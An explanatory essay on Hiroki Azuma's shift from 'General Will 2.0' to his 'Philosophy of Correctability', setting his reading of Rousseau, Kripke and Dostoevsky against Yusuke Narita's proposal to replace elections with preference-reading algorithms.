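# Hiroki Azuma's "Philosophy of Correctability" and his critique of algorithmic democracy

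## What did Azuma propose in "General Will 2.0"?

Hiroki Azuma (born 1971) is a Japanese philosopher and cultural critic who founded the publishing house Genron. In *Philosophy of Correctability* (2023), he argued against replacing political discussion with data and algorithms. He mainly criticised Yusuke Narita, who wants to replace elections with algorithms that choose policies from data on people's behaviour. Azuma countered such proposals with "correctability", his word for a community's capacity to reinterpret its rules and its past while remaining the same community.

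Twelve years earlier, Azuma's position had been much closer to Narita's. In *General Will 2.0* (Japanese 2011, English 2014), he proposed reading a people's unconscious wishes from the traces they leave online and showing them to the politicians who deliberate. The book applies the idea of a database, which he took from his work on pop culture, to politics. Public Seminar's *Otaku Philosophy* (2015) recounts that his 2001 study of otaku (obsessive fans of anime, manga and games) described a culture that had stopped looking for one big story behind its works and organised itself around a database of characters and features.

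Azuma thought the difficulty was more philosophical than technical. He expected engineers to work out sooner or later how to collect and analyse what people write online. But political theorists such as Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas treat good politics as deliberation, or reasoned public discussion before a decision. On this view, a tweet is an immature opinion that discussion has yet to improve. In *How Will the Internet Change the World?*, a lecture to the staff of a consulting firm, Azuma (2013) said that humanities scholars get past this kind of obstacle by rereading a classic, as he did with Rousseau.

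### Rousseau's two wills

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the will of all from the general will. The will of all is the sum of what individuals privately want, and it can be wrong. The general will is the will of a people as one body, aimed at the common interest. Rousseau held that it is always right and that citizens must obey it, which is why many readers have seen totalitarianism in the idea.

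Rousseau also separated the general will from government. People first form a society by contract with one another, and the general will arises with it. They then set up a government to carry out that will. The government may be a monarchy or an aristocracy, and the people may replace it when they like. This separation gives Azuma a reason to look for the general will outside parliaments, parties and ministries.

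Most philosophers have treated the general will as a guiding ideal that doesn't exist anywhere. Azuma instead took Rousseau literally, relying mainly on two passages.

In one of them, Rousseau writes that if we take the private wills and remove "the pluses and the minuses which cancel each other out", the sum of the remaining differences is the general will. Azuma suggests that Rousseau was trying to describe vectors, a concept mathematicians did not yet have. A scalar has only a size, while a vector also has a direction. Weights are scalars: two people of 50 kg weigh 100 kg together. Velocities are vectors, so an object moving south at 50 km/h inside a plane flying north at 50 km/h is stationary to someone on the ground. On this reading, the will of all is a sum of scalars and the general will is a sum of vectors. Azuma gives the political example of one voter who wants more welfare for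 the old and another who wants more for the young. A government that ignores the direction of these demands promises both, and social spending rises sharply.

To see the difference, suppose each voter's will is a pair of numbers. The first is positive if the voter wants to move money towards the old and negative if towards the young, and the second is how much the voter wants a new hospital. One voter's will is (3, 1) and the other's is (−3, 2). Their sizes are about 3.2 and 3.6, so adding the sizes gives 6.8 units of demand. Adding the pairs gives (0, 3), because the voters' opposing wishes about the old and the young cancel out, while the hospital, which both want, remains.

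The numbers are kind to Rousseau here. Change the second will to (−1, 2) and the sum is (2, 3), so part of the first voter's private demand survives, simply because the other voter opposed it less strongly. Adding vectors gives the net balance of what people want. That is the common interest only when the opposed parts happen to match. (Azuma, who calls his interpretation an amateur's idea, does not claim that Rousseau had a usable formula. He claims that Rousseau thought of the general will as something one could compute.)

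In the other passage, Rousseau wrote that if adequately informed citizens deliberated without communicating among themselves, the general will would always emerge from their many small differences. Azuma insists on reading this literally. Nobody talks to anybody, and each person puts their will into some abstract space, where the general will forms. A standard Japanese translation has "unless they form factions" here. In the 2013 lecture, Azuma called that a plain mistranslation by translators who could not imagine what the sentence described, though people who live with the internet easily can.

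Rousseau probably didn't mean that. *Rousseau meets Azuma*, an early academic response by Roth and Schäfer written as an imaginary conversation, notes that *communication* in the French of the time meant a tie or connection between people. The sentences after the disputed one are about factions. Rousseau says that once citizens gather in blocs, there are only as many voters as there are blocs, and the differences become too few. Roth and Schäfer side with the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who thinks Rousseau was hostile to factions because they press their members to voice the group's opinion instead of their own judgement. The context strongly supports this reading and suggests that the translator whom Azuma corrected was right.

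On either reading, the sum needs independent contributions. But Azuma loses Rousseau's authority for a politics without discussion, which is a real loss because he turned to Rousseau for that authority. He can still defend the design on its merits.

Kato (加藤, 2019), in *ルソーの「一般意志」とは何か* ("What Is Rousseau's 'General Will'?"), makes the more fundamental objection that the pooled knowledge or wishes of individuals are the will of all, whatever one calls them, and that Azuma completely misreads the general will by identifying it with a database. Azuma can partly answer this, because his sum cancels opposed wishes and the will of all does not. But Kato holds that a general will needs people who already hold back their self-interest out of pity, each seeking a good that does the least harm to others. Adding up people's wishes cannot supply this concern for others if the wishes themselves lack it.

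### From will to desire

Azuma would not have claimed that it was there. The general will he found online is often ugly, but he wanted it anyway, for reasons he drew from Freud, the second name in the book's subtitle.

Hobbes and Locke thought people formed society by calculation, to protect their lives and property. Azuma reads Rousseau as saying that a calculating person would avoid society, and that people form one because pity draws them towards each other before they have reasoned about it. Freud later developed a theory of such forces, which he called the unconscious. In the book, Google stands for the technology that makes them visible across a whole population. In *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, Teraoka (2017) summarises the book as claiming that contemporary society already has, in Google, a mechanism that collects people's wills and desires without needing conscious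 communication.

Azuma said in 2013 that before the internet, people could see only a country's conscious side, the respectable sentiments in newspapers and parliamentary debates, but now they can also see what its people crave and hate. Markets had long registered what people want, but shoppers can't express through a purchase the wish that nobody buy a product, and people express that wish constantly online. Azuma remarked that "general desire" might be a better translation than "general will", since the French *volonté* is close to the "want" in wanting a coffee.

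Azuma's favourite illustration was Amazon. Customers buy without consulting one another, and the company's software uses their purchases to predict what each will buy next. If a customer refuses a recommendation, the refusal is added to the data, so the database remains as complete as before. Azuma used this example to explain Rousseau's claim that the general will never errs, because it accurately reflects what the mass of people want, whether or not they ought to want it. He explained the duty to obey the general will in the same way, replacing "you must buy this" with "you will very probably buy this".

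The illustration is clever, but it applies only to the record of purchases, which cannot be wrong about what people bought. Recommendations are inferred from that record and are often wrong. A politician who looks at online data has the same problem as the recommender, since someone has to infer from clicks and insults what the public will put up with.

Azuma had also just seen his tweets about a reporting trip to Chernobyl draw little response, while a crowdfunding appeal for the same trip raised about 6.1 million yen. He tentatively explained the difference by suggesting that people repost what cannot hurt them, whereas they can give money without anyone watching. This fits his view that the internet reveals the most about people when they use it alone. It also means that the "general desire" a government sees will depend on which site it looks at.

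### A constraint on politicians

Azuma did not want this desire to rule. Roth and Schäfer say he changed his mind while writing the book, which grew out of monthly essays, moving from a democracy run entirely on aggregated private behaviour to a compromise. In the finished model, the government sits between the ordinary public sphere, where people argue, and the database of what they unconsciously want, and checks each against the other.

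Azuma's prototype for this was Niconico, a Japanese video site where viewers' comments scroll across the picture. A local assembly that already broadcasts its debates could show citizens' reactions the same way. Software could estimate how many comments came from the district, or from men and from women, and could display comments in larger letters if their writers logged in under their real names. Azuma said that all this was easy in 2013 and that the only obstacle was people's attitudes. He dismissed the worry that nobody can debate properly under a stream of complaints, saying that politicians should simply do so.

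Azuma's example was 2channel, an anonymous Japanese message board where people wrote that welfare recipients get too much, gamble the money away, and might as well starve. The writers did not argue with each other, and they were often quite well informed because they spent their days searching the web. These are Rousseau's conditions as Azuma understands them, so he concluded that 2channel comes very close to the general will. People who consider the same question in a setting where they adjust to one another will agree that a society has to help its members.

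Azuma argued that politicians should follow the deliberated conclusion and keep welfare. A state that followed the general will would abolish it, and would probably go to war with its neighbours too. But the resentment is also real, and a government that denies it will not know when it is about to erupt. He compared public feeling to a budget, because even a perfectly right policy will fail if there is no money for it or if people cannot emotionally accept it. He suggested publishing a "beta version" of a policy to see how people react, because a really violent reaction is a sign that the policy will run into trouble somewhere. When Iwao Nakatani of the host firm asked whether the general will was not a common good but only information that might help in forming one, Azuma agreed.

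The budget comparison is the best argument in the lecture, and it does not depend on Rousseau. But it assumes that the data fairly measure public feeling, which is a weak point in the proposal. Roth and Schäfer note that a system that collects what people say online leaves out those who are not online. They ask what right anyone has to treat semi-private chatter as a political statement without consulting the people who wrote it. They add that whoever writes the software decides what the politicians will see. Azuma's use of large letters for real names is a small example, since the designer decides whose anger looks bigger.

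Later in the same discussion, Azuma observed that online contact can produce a mass movement around a desire that nobody had at the start. This raises a further difficulty because, if he is right, a wave of fury at welfare recipients may be partly a product of the message board, and the people writing there are not the isolated citizens his reading of Rousseau requires.

### What the general will cannot do

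The audience in 2013 pressed him on how far the model could go, and his answers set fairly narrow limits.

Some of them concern time. Azuma said that desires are momentary, and that people often satisfy one and then wonder why they spent the money. A decision seems rational when it holds up over a longer period. Elections every four or six years are useful because they are slow, while online opinion can turn from adoring a politician to loathing them within days. He wanted to keep the slow process separate from the fast one. One listener objected that the candidate who flatters desire will still win on election day. Azuma replied that one might ban politicians from television and newspapers, but admitted that this was unlikely. The listener then asked how voters would tell which politicians were good. Azuma found that hard to answer because he did not believe that the masses can select an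 elite.

The general will can also reject things, but it cannot build anything. It can bring down a regime, as in the French Revolution and the Arab Spring, because it expresses what people do not want. Deciding what should come next requires setting values, which the general will cannot do.

Azuma supported this with an argument about open-source software, which large numbers of volunteers write and improve together. A questioner had mentioned reports that Iceland was revising its constitution in a similar way. Azuma replied that open source works because contributors can settle disputes by a standard outside the group. They can run the program and see whether a change makes it work or fail, or run faster or slower. Natural scientists can work collectively because they can settle disputes by measurement. He argued that people writing a constitution have no such test and must also supply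 the values by which they judge it, so their reasoning is circular and they never reach a conclusion. He made an exception for small communities, of perhaps 100,000 people, where residents know each other and can smooth over disagreements offline.

The contrast between a program and a constitution is a good one, but Azuma was wrong to conclude from it that an elite of some kind must set a country's direction. Experts have no outside standard either, so if the circle makes it impossible for a crowd to write a constitution, it makes it impossible for them too. Yet countries do have constitutions, mostly because somebody called a vote and the losers accepted the result. The argument shows that no automatic test can settle questions of value, but not who should settle them.

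Azuma's model still needed an elite, but he had just said that elections do not produce one. He hesantly suggested that something like the Chinese Communist Party might suit the model. In his description, the party deliberates, a rough capitalism outside it serves as the general will, and the leaders watch that will closely without simply obeying it. Nakatani pointed out that the Chinese leadership also censors the internet and identifies people who might sway opinion there. Azuma said he could see no alternative to a state that monitors the visible unconscious and at times steers or suppresses it. He added that this could easily endanger free speech and human rights, and that he did not know where the balance lay. The data were meant to restrain politicians, but this arrangement would let politicians use them to control the public.

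## What is Narita's unconscious data democracy, and why does Azuma reject it?

Azuma's 2011 model kept politicians and gave them more information about the public. Yusuke Narita, an economist at Yale, would hand most of their work to software. In the Japanese subtitle of *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (*22世紀の民主主義*), Narita (2022) predicts that elections will become algorithms and politicians will become cats. He writes that he is sure nothing in Japan will change even if young people vote, and he would rather they changed the rules of the game.

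### The case against elections

Narita began with economic data. In *Curse of Democracy* (2021), he and Ayumi Sudo, then a Yale student, found that the economies of more democratic countries had grown more slowly since 2001. These countries also had more Covid deaths per capita in 2020.

Narita and Sudo used instrumental variables because a simple comparison could not show that democracy caused the slower growth. Democracies tend to be rich, and rich countries often grow slowly. An instrument is something that makes a country more or less democratic but affects its growth in no other way. If the countries it made more democratic also grew more slowly, democracy is the likely reason. They tried five instruments and got the same result each time. They traced the slower growth to weaker investment and trade.

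Narita offered an explanation in *The Future of Democracy*, a newspaper article from the same year. He argued that epidemics, internet businesses and online rumours all grow explosively, faster than ordinary people can follow. A government has to act before the explosion, and one that waits for public opinion acts too late. Sugitani (杉谷, 2023) notes in a scholarly review of the book, *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』*, that this sets Narita apart from critics who simply think voters are stupid.

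The evidence is weaker than five matching results suggest. Whatever in a country's past shaped its politics probably also shaped its schools, laws and trade, in which case the instrumental variable could affect growth through those as well. By Narita's own account, poor autocracies were catching up with rich democracies, which they might have done under any regime. The Covid figures cover one year and depend on governments counting their dead honestly. More importantly, the autocracies that grew fast did not govern by reading their citizens' unconscious wishes, so the data show at most that democracies have a problem and cannot support Narita's solution to it.

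Narita first considers two other solutions. One is to repair democracy. A country could pay politicians by results, or guarantee re-election to those who hit a target such as GDP growth. It could set fixed terms or a retirement age, so that politicians with no further election to win would stop courting voters. Sugitani adds media regulation, electronic voting and electoral reforms to narrow the gap between generations. Narita sees some merit in these ideas but thinks they will fail, because the politicians who would have to pass them owe their seats to the present rules.

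The other is to leave. Narita says tax havens already hold about a tenth of the world's financial assets, and he imagines similar "democracy havens" that compete for citizens as companies compete for customers. The Seasteading Institute, associated with the investor Peter Thiel, plans autonomous states floating on the high seas. Narita has some sympathy for this, but those who stay behind still live in a failing democracy.

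Narita's point about sitting politicians is strong, but it is also a problem for his own scheme, which needs the same politicians to vote to abolish elections.

### From behaviour to policy

The scheme has two steps. In the first, algorithms use data on people's behaviour to infer what they want. Narita divides this step into "evidence-based goal discovery", which finds the issues people care about, and "evidence-based value judgement", which finds the outcomes they prefer. In the second, algorithms use evidence to choose the policies that best produce those outcomes. Nobody needs to vote or deliberate. Because politicians no longer need to be competent, they can serve as mascots and could be replaced by cats.

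Sugitani traces the first step to a 2019 essay in which Narita attacked evidence-based policy, the practice of choosing policies by rigorously testing what works. Narita argued that as long as politicians pick the goals, researchers only supply the powerful with flattering evidence. If the goals also came from data, he argued, no politician could manipulate them.

Suppose a town can afford either longer nursery hours or more buses. Trials suggest that longer nursery hours would improve parents' lives by 5 points and old people's by 1, while more buses would improve them by 2 and 5. The behavioural data imply that residents give parents a weight of 0.6 and old people a weight of 0.4. The algorithm chooses the plan with the highest weighted sum, which is its objective function. The nursery plan scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and the buses score 3.2, so the town gets longer nursery hours. With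 equal weights, the scores are 3.0 and 3.5, and the town gets buses. Even if the trials are flawless, changing each weight by 0.1 is enough to reverse the decision.

Narita has good reasons for wanting to get those weights from data. A ballot carries very little information, because a voter picks one candidate every few years and each candidate comes with a bundle of policies. Someone who cares only about nursery hours has no way to say so. nishio (2023), a set of reading notes on the book, describes this as a bandwidth problem: people who grew up online do not think one upload every four years is enough. In these notes, elections become one of many channels for data on public opinion instead of the only one. Referendums would not solve the problem, because every additional vote takes people's time and attention. Narita would have an algorithm do that work instead.

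Narita would combine many channels because each one distorts in its own way. The model is ensemble learning, in which programmers average the predictions of many different programs so that their mistakes partly cancel. Averaging helps less when the mistakes are more correlated. If each of *n* channels has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). For example, if 25 channels are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points about support for some policy, their average is typically wrong by 2 points when the errors are uncorrelated, but by about 7 when the correlation is 0.5. Adding more channels would barely reduce that 7-point error.

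Channels that record behaviour are likely to share errors, because they all miss people who leave few digital traces and all measure what people do, which may differ from what they would defend if asked. An ensemble's estimates can also normally be checked against an outcome, such as whether a shop's customer bought a book, but nobody can observe the true public will to check an estimate of it. Azuma's contrast between a program and a constitution applies here too.

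Sugitani makes this point with Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, in which Japan renounces war. Whether to amend it depends on how one reads the international situation, what one thinks of the last war, and what kind of country Japan ought to be. Evidence can help only with the first. An algorithm could instead measure which side people prefer, but polls are often close to even and a crisis abroad could swing them. Sugitani doubts that anyone should rewrite a constitution each time the polls shift.

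He also has a deeper worry, which he calls nihilism. Narita objects to elections but keeps the democratic assumption that whatever the people want is legitimate. Sugitani argues that a system that satisfies preferences faster gives people no occasion to ask whether those preferences are worth satisfying. This is a fair criticism, though much of electoral politics doesn't prompt that question either.

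### How far Narita is from "General Will 2.0"

Sugitani thinks Narita's proposal will immediately remind readers who know some philosophy of "General Will 2.0", and reports that Narita himself admits the idea is not very new. The proposal does resemble Azuma's, especially the version Azuma gave up while writing his book.

The two finished models differ most clearly in how they treat the message board's fury at welfare recipients. Azuma wanted politicians to reckon with this anger and keep welfare anyway, while under Narita's scheme the anger becomes part of the goal. Narita could reply that it would be a small part, because he wants to use as many sources as possible, whereas Azuma looked mainly at what people do and write online. The rest of people's behaviour might well be kinder than their posts. But then the fate of welfare depends on how much weight the message board gets, and somebody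 has to set that weight. In *On Democracy in the 21.5th Century*, nishio outlines a similar critique of Narita, warning of rule by technocrats and asking how anyone is to select the data and the algorithms.

By 2019 Azuma also had doubts about the speed of such systems. In a three-way discussion that Sugitani quotes, he said that a general will measured in real time becomes unstable because people's opinions change from one day to the next. Narita, by contrast, criticizes elections for being slow. Sugitani suspects that a government able to track daily changes in opinion might be unable to decide anything. An engineer could average the data over a year, but would then be deciding how long a wish must last before it counts.

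### The Singularity as a story about history

In *Philosophy of Correctability*, Azuma used the term "artificial intelligence democracy" (人工知能民主主義) for proposals, like Narita's, to replace political discussion with data and AI. He thought their appeal came partly from belief in the Singularity, the idea that AI will overtake human intelligence and that history as we know it will then end.

The critic Jang Eun-su writes in *A Society Where Artificial Intelligence Delivers Oracles Becomes Unhappy* (Asia Business Daily, 2024) that Azuma's targets include the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expects people to start merging with machines by 2029 and to become one with AI by 2045, after which their intelligence will spread through the universe. Azuma regards this as mysticism without evidence and an invitation to totalitarianism. Kurzweil has called freeing thought from biology a spiritual endeavour.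 Jang sees the same faith in the wish to let AI judge court cases, diagnose patients and replace quarrelling parliaments, in the belief that people are biased and AI always decides optimally. He compares this to consulting the oracle at Delphi.

Azuma returned to the subject in March 2026, in a public dialogue with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. In Tang and Azuma, he calls the Singularity "another version of Marxism". Marxists also believed history was heading for an endpoint, a workers' paradise that would transform the family, property and everything else. That story collapsed in 1989, and Azuma thinks engineers have since revived it in the language of science. He does not expect anyone to stop it. Tang called it a story of salvation that is dangerous because it concentrates power in whoever builds the machine.

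Narita also likes to write on the scale of world history. He describes the flight from democracy as a revolution to follow the French and Russian revolutions, and thinks democracy could lose to "the despotism of science and the tyranny of intellect".

This is a weak argument against unconscious data democracy, though. A story can be true even if it has the same plot as a false one, and Kurzweil's includes dates, so people can check it. Jang also repeats the doubt that machine learning may suddenly reach its limits and stagnate for a long time, but AI has improved very quickly since the book came out. Narita's scheme also doesn't require the Singularity, only software that can estimate preferences and compare policies. Someone can reject Kurzweil's predictions and still think that elections are a poor way to find out what people want.

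### The man who insists on five

Azuma's better objection is about what such a system does to the people in it. According to Jang, he argues that AI optimisation converges on the normal distribution, the bell curve in which most cases lie near the average, and so ignores small things like one person's happiness. Taken literally, this is wrong, because software can optimise for unusual people too. A music service, for example, would lose its customers if it played everyone the average song.

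A related point is sound, however. A statistical prediction about a person describes other people who resemble that person, so it can be very accurate and still leave out whatever the person has yet to decide.

Bail decisions illustrate this because some judges already use such predictions. Narita's *自然実験としてのアルゴリズム* ("Algorithms as Natural Experiments") describes COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a defendant will reoffend. Many American judges take its scores into account. If 600 of 1,000 past defendants of the same age and with similar records reoffended after release, a new defendant who matches them gets a score of 60%. If the court detains everyone with that score, about 400 of every 1,000 people it detains would not have reoffended.

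The defendant says that he is not like the others, since he has stopped drinking and moved to another town. A good program can take this into account. If only 45% of those who did both went on to reoffend, for example, his score falls. The program can turn everything he says about himself into another variable, and each one puts him in a smaller and better-chosen group. But he mainly wants to promise the court that he won't do it again, and he makes that promise true by keeping it. If the court detains him, he cannot keep it, and the records will never show that he would have kept it.

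Azuma takes his example from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator rebels against the belief that reason will put society in order. As Azuma retells it in Tang and Azuma, everyone says that two plus two is four, and this man insists on five. Azuma thinks that some people will want to overturn even a correct answer because it suffocates them, and that politics has to have room for them. He says that much of the technology people now build for democracy helps those who are already willing to accept the correct answer.

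This is close to a reversal of Azuma's Amazon example, in which a customer's refusal was just more data. Narita can still treat refusal that way. If people hate a policy, their behaviour will show it, and the algorithms will take account of it, probably sooner than a parliament would. His scheme can therefore register refusal, but only as a quantity to be weighed against others. The man who insists on five rejects the weighing itself, and his protest can enter the calculation only as a little more dissatisfaction.

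Azuma also said in 2026 that his greatest current worry about AI was that people are changing how they express themselves so that AI can process them more easily. This bears directly on Narita's proposal, because its data are valuable when people produce them without thinking about politics. Once policy follows behaviour, people have a reason to change their behaviour to influence policy. Someone who wants a clinic nearby, for example, could search for symptoms every evening. Voters and lobbyists game elections too, but elections were not designed to rely on unconscious behaviour.

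A defender of algorithms can correctly reply that officials also classify people. A judge without a risk score still thinks that young men with certain records tend to reoffend, but applies this belief less consistently and perhaps without noticing. The law also sorts people by age and offence. An algorithm's categories are at least written down, so others can inspect them. The objection to algorithms therefore fails if it is only that they classify people.

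One difference remains. The defendant can speak to the judge, who may be persuaded and can be made to give reasons for the decision. An official who ignores him has failed at part of the job, whereas a program that treats his promise as one more variable is working as its designers intended. This is a reason not to let a score decide the case, but it is no objection to showing the judge a score, which is how courts use COMPAS and roughly how Azuma once wanted parliaments to use the general will.

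## What is correctability, and what did Azuma revise?

Azuma built *Philosophy of Correctability* on the idea that a judge, or a whole country, can come to think they have misunderstood a rule. The book, which Genron published in August 2023, combines a theory of community with a criticism of the hopes people place in AI. The National Diet Library's summary describes its subject as the value of making mistakes at a time when people allow only what is correct. Urbanomic's English translation, by John D. Person, was delayed from April 2026 to the autumn, and booksellers most recently gave dates in November.

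### A family that changes its rules

Azuma takes his model of community from the family, which he calls "the community of correctability" in a line Urbanomic quotes from his *Philosophy of Correctability* (2026). Greek philosophers contrasted the polis, the city where citizens meet, with the oikos, the household. According to the publisher's description of the book, Azuma thinks the familiar contrast between an open civil society and a closed family is a product of this Western tradition. A family is closed, since strangers can't simply join, but it can drastically change its rules about who belongs. The tourist, whom Azuma described in an earlier book as neither friend nor enemy to the people he visits, becomes a kind of relative in this one.

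Suppose a family's shop has passed to the eldest son for three generations, and in each generation the eldest child happened to be a boy. Then the eldest is a girl. She wants the shop, and after some argument she gets it. Her grandfather now says that the rule was always that the shop goes to the eldest child. He isn't exactly lying. All three handovers fit his version as well as they fit the old one, and nobody had ever needed to tell the two apart. The family has reinterpreted its rule and its own past, and it is still the same family. Azuma calls the capacity to do this correctability. (It is not corrigibility, which is an AI system's acceptance of correction by its operators.)

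The book's account of rules draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who found no feature common to all games. Board games, card games and ball games overlap in various ways, like relatives who share a nose or a walk. So no list of features can settle in advance whether a new activity is a game. Wittgenstein also remarked that people playing with a ball in a field sometimes change the rules as they play.

Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks on rules into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Azuma relies on Kripke's interpretation. In the puzzle, a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked to add 68 and 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, claiming that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

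| Sum | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Her past answers can't refute him, because they are right for both operations. Her teacher's explanation of addition as counting two heaps together doesn't help either, since the sceptic can give "counting" a deviant meaning too. She might reply that she was always disposed to say 125, and would have said it last year if anyone had asked. Kripke rejected this as well, because the sceptic asked what she ought to say, not what she is disposed to say. People are sometimes disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, nobody concludes that she means some other operation for which her answers are right.

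This reply about dispositions is the part of the puzzle that matters most for politics, because Narita's algorithms would estimate people's dispositions. The algorithms might predict perfectly what people will choose without showing what those people's principles require.

In Kripke's own solution, nothing in the woman's head settles what she means, but other people count her as adding as long as her answers mostly agree with theirs, and they correct her when she makes a mistake. If she keeps saying 5, they stop trusting her sums. Azuma adds that the community can later reinterpret the rule it uses to correct people and still regard itself as playing the same game.

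Many Wittgenstein scholars think Kripke misread him. In the paragraph that Kripke made famous, Wittgenstein adds that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, and a child who has learnt to add doesn't need to consult the neighbours about 68 + 57. Azuma can concede this, because he needs only the weaker claim that the record leaves several sensible readings of some rules open, as it did for the shop and very often does for political principles.

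### From sums to politics

Article 14 of the Japanese constitution makes all people equal under the law. The criminal code nevertheless punished the murder of a parent more harshly than other murders, with death or life imprisonment. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1950. In 1973, in the case of a woman who had killed her abusive father, the court held that the provision violated Article 14, though most of the judges objected only to the penalty's severity. Nobody had amended the article between the two rulings. A program trained on the court's decisions up to 1972 would have learnt that the harsher penalty was compatible with equality.

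With this case in mind, one can set out the argument from correctability against algorithmic government in four steps:

1. Past data do not fix what a people's principles mean, because more than one reading fits the same record.
2. People settle the meaning among themselves, and settle it again when somebody objects.
3. A system that reads the general will from data treats that meaning as already fixed.
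4. The system therefore shuts out the process that gives the general will its content.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, the claim that the system treats the meaning as fixed. Its points about data and objectors apply to every kind of government. Parliaments and courts also have only the past to go on, so Kripke's puzzle alone is no reason to prefer politicians to software. The third step also looks false at first sight, because Narita's algorithms would update whenever people's behaviour changed, perhaps every day.

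To defend it, Azuma needs to distinguish a change from a correction. If people buy umbrellas in June and sandals in July, their wishes have changed, but neither purchase was a mistake. The judges of 1973 made a correction, because they held that the judges of 1950 had got Article 14 wrong. In the town that had to choose between nursery hours and buses, new data can lower the weight on parents from 0.6 to 0.5, but it can't show that deriving the weights from behaviour was wrong. Somebody has to object to that method, and other people have to accept the objection as a reason.

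Azuma said in Tang and Azuma that once people set standards by efficiency and optimisation, they end up enslaved by those standards, which is what nineteenth-century Marxists called alienation. Any fixed target carries this risk, including the ones that human officials set. Whether software could leave room for corrections depends on how people design it and who may change it, and nothing in Kripke rules out software that does.

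### A will that nobody can compute in advance

The argument undermines most of Azuma's 2011 account of the general will, in which that will already existed in the data and only had to be calculated. If a people settles the meaning of its principles as it goes along, it has no finished will to calculate. Its members can say what they were committed to only afterwards, as the grandfather did.

Another passage in Rousseau suits correctability better than the two Azuma relied on in 2011. Rousseau writes that when an assembly votes on a law, the citizen on the losing side learns that he was mistaken about the general will. People thus discover the general will through a public act. But Rousseau lets the vote settle the matter, whereas under correctability the majority can also be mistaken and may find that out twenty years later.

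In 2026 Azuma praised Audrey Tang's work for "a transcendentality that arises from within relations". In other words, a standard can have authority over each person even though it comes only from how people deal with one another. Kripke's community has such a standard for addition. A general will would have to be one too if it is to bind citizens without already existing in a database.

One problem with Azuma's definition is that almost any change can pass for a correction. A government that abolishes elections can say it has finally understood what democracy meant, and a nationalist can "correct" a country's memory of its war crimes. The definition excludes neither, because the community may remain recognisably the same in both cases. The example of the family does little to solve this problem, since the master of the Greek household decided while his wife and slaves had no say, and the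 grandfather in the shop may have prevailed only because he was the loudest.

One could require that a correction leave people free to object to it in turn. The judgment of 1973 meets this requirement, while abolishing elections does not. The requirement seems right, but it relies on rights to speak and to oppose that no theory of rule-following provides. Azuma acknowledges that the process can be harsh. In Tang and Azuma, he says that a state must sometimes act as a single body, above all in security and diplomacy, and that merging people's conflicting ideas at such moments often involves violence and probably can't be done by reason alone.

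### Two kinds of five

Kripke's sceptic says that 68 + 57 is 5, and Dostoevsky's underground man, in Azuma's retelling, insists that two plus two is five. The sceptic proposes another reading of the rule, and one can argue with him about it. The underground man knows that the answer is four, but objects because he can't bear an answer that leaves him nothing to decide. In the novel he grants that "twice two makes four" is an excellent thing, and adds only that "twice two makes five" can be charming as well.

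The underground man fears something close to what Narita hopes for. He imagines a future in which scientists have worked out all human actions in advance and listed them in tables, like logarithms, so that anyone can look up what he will do. If someone tells him that the tables will include his rebellion, he replies that a man would go mad on purpose to be rid of them. He is mostly saying that he wants his life to depend on his own decisions. His reply is a poor prediction, since a good enough table would include the madness, but a more accurate table would still not give him what he wants.

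This also makes the underground man a harder case for correctability than the defendant of 1973. Her lawyers offered the court a better reading of Article 14 that it could accept, whereas he has no better reading to offer. Azuma said in 2026 that the correctability he has in mind "goes beyond technology alone", and asked whether democracy can include dissent and protest that arise outside the technological system, from people who don't even want to enter its framework. He called this the most critical challenge ahead but didn't say how to meet it.

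It is worth making room for objectors because someone who senses that a shared rule has gone wrong often can't yet say what should replace it, and will look merely stubborn for a while. But most people who insist that the answer is five are just wrong. A government that makes room for them still has to add up its budget correctly, and it can listen to their objections without adopting them.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

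Azuma's 2023 revision is smaller than it may look, because he had already abandoned government by data while writing "General Will 2.0". Correctability instead rules out the claim that the data contain the general will. In the 2013 lecture, Azuma still called the general will a collective unconscious and said that Rousseau had nothing to do with deliberation. He thought Rousseau's idea was a very good theory of general desire that people had mistaken for the foundation of democracy. But if a general will depends on people working out what they have committed themselves to, a record of their desires can only be evidence for that discussion.

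He also came to give refusal a larger role. His 2013 model relied on an elite because he thought the public could reject proposals but not create them. Correctability offers a possible way around this, because if objections lead a community to reinterpret its rules, the people who object are already helping to shape those rules. They still need someone to draft the new law, but that is a much smaller job than setting a country's values.

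Azuma kept the idea that data are worth looking at. In Tang and Azuma, he distinguishes between technology that extends what people can do and technology that does things for them. Tang, who can't read Japanese, had used a language model to learn what was in one of his books before they met, and he counted this as extending her understanding. He contrasted it with having AI read a book so that one never reads it oneself, and worried that AI development is moving in that direction. By this test, showing an assembly the public's anger extends what politicians can see, while letting an algorithm choose the policy is delegation. But extension can easily become delegation, since a politician who reads only the software's summary of public anger, and never checks it, has delegated a good part of the job.

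Azuma also kept his doubts about pure deliberation. When a student asked about Habermas, who had died the night before the dialogue with Tang, Azuma replied that Habermas's public sphere rests on language and reason and would have trouble accepting shared feeling, which also reaches people through culture and commodities. He traced a political failure to this view, saying that Habermas barely criticised NATO's 1999 bombing of Belgrade because he saw it as a rational civilisation acting against barbaric states.

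That is rather unfair. In his essay on the war, *Bestiality and Humanity* (1999), Habermas defended the intervention as a step towards a law of world citizens, but he warned that NATO must not routinely authorise itself. Even if he misjudged the war, that would not show that reasoned discussion is a bad way to make decisions.

Azuma's more interesting reason for his doubts is his belief that words now divide people, while the things they make together connect them. He sees this as a reversal of the historical relationship, in which politics magnified people's differences and literature let them feel alike. The key concept, he said, is durability, and he described tradition as a commons that everyone built. Hannah Arendt, one of the philosophers he rereads in the book, likewise thought that things that outlast their makers give people a world in common. This supports the idea of correctability,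 because a community that keeps reinterpreting its rules needs something else to hold it together meanwhile, as the family in the example had its shop.

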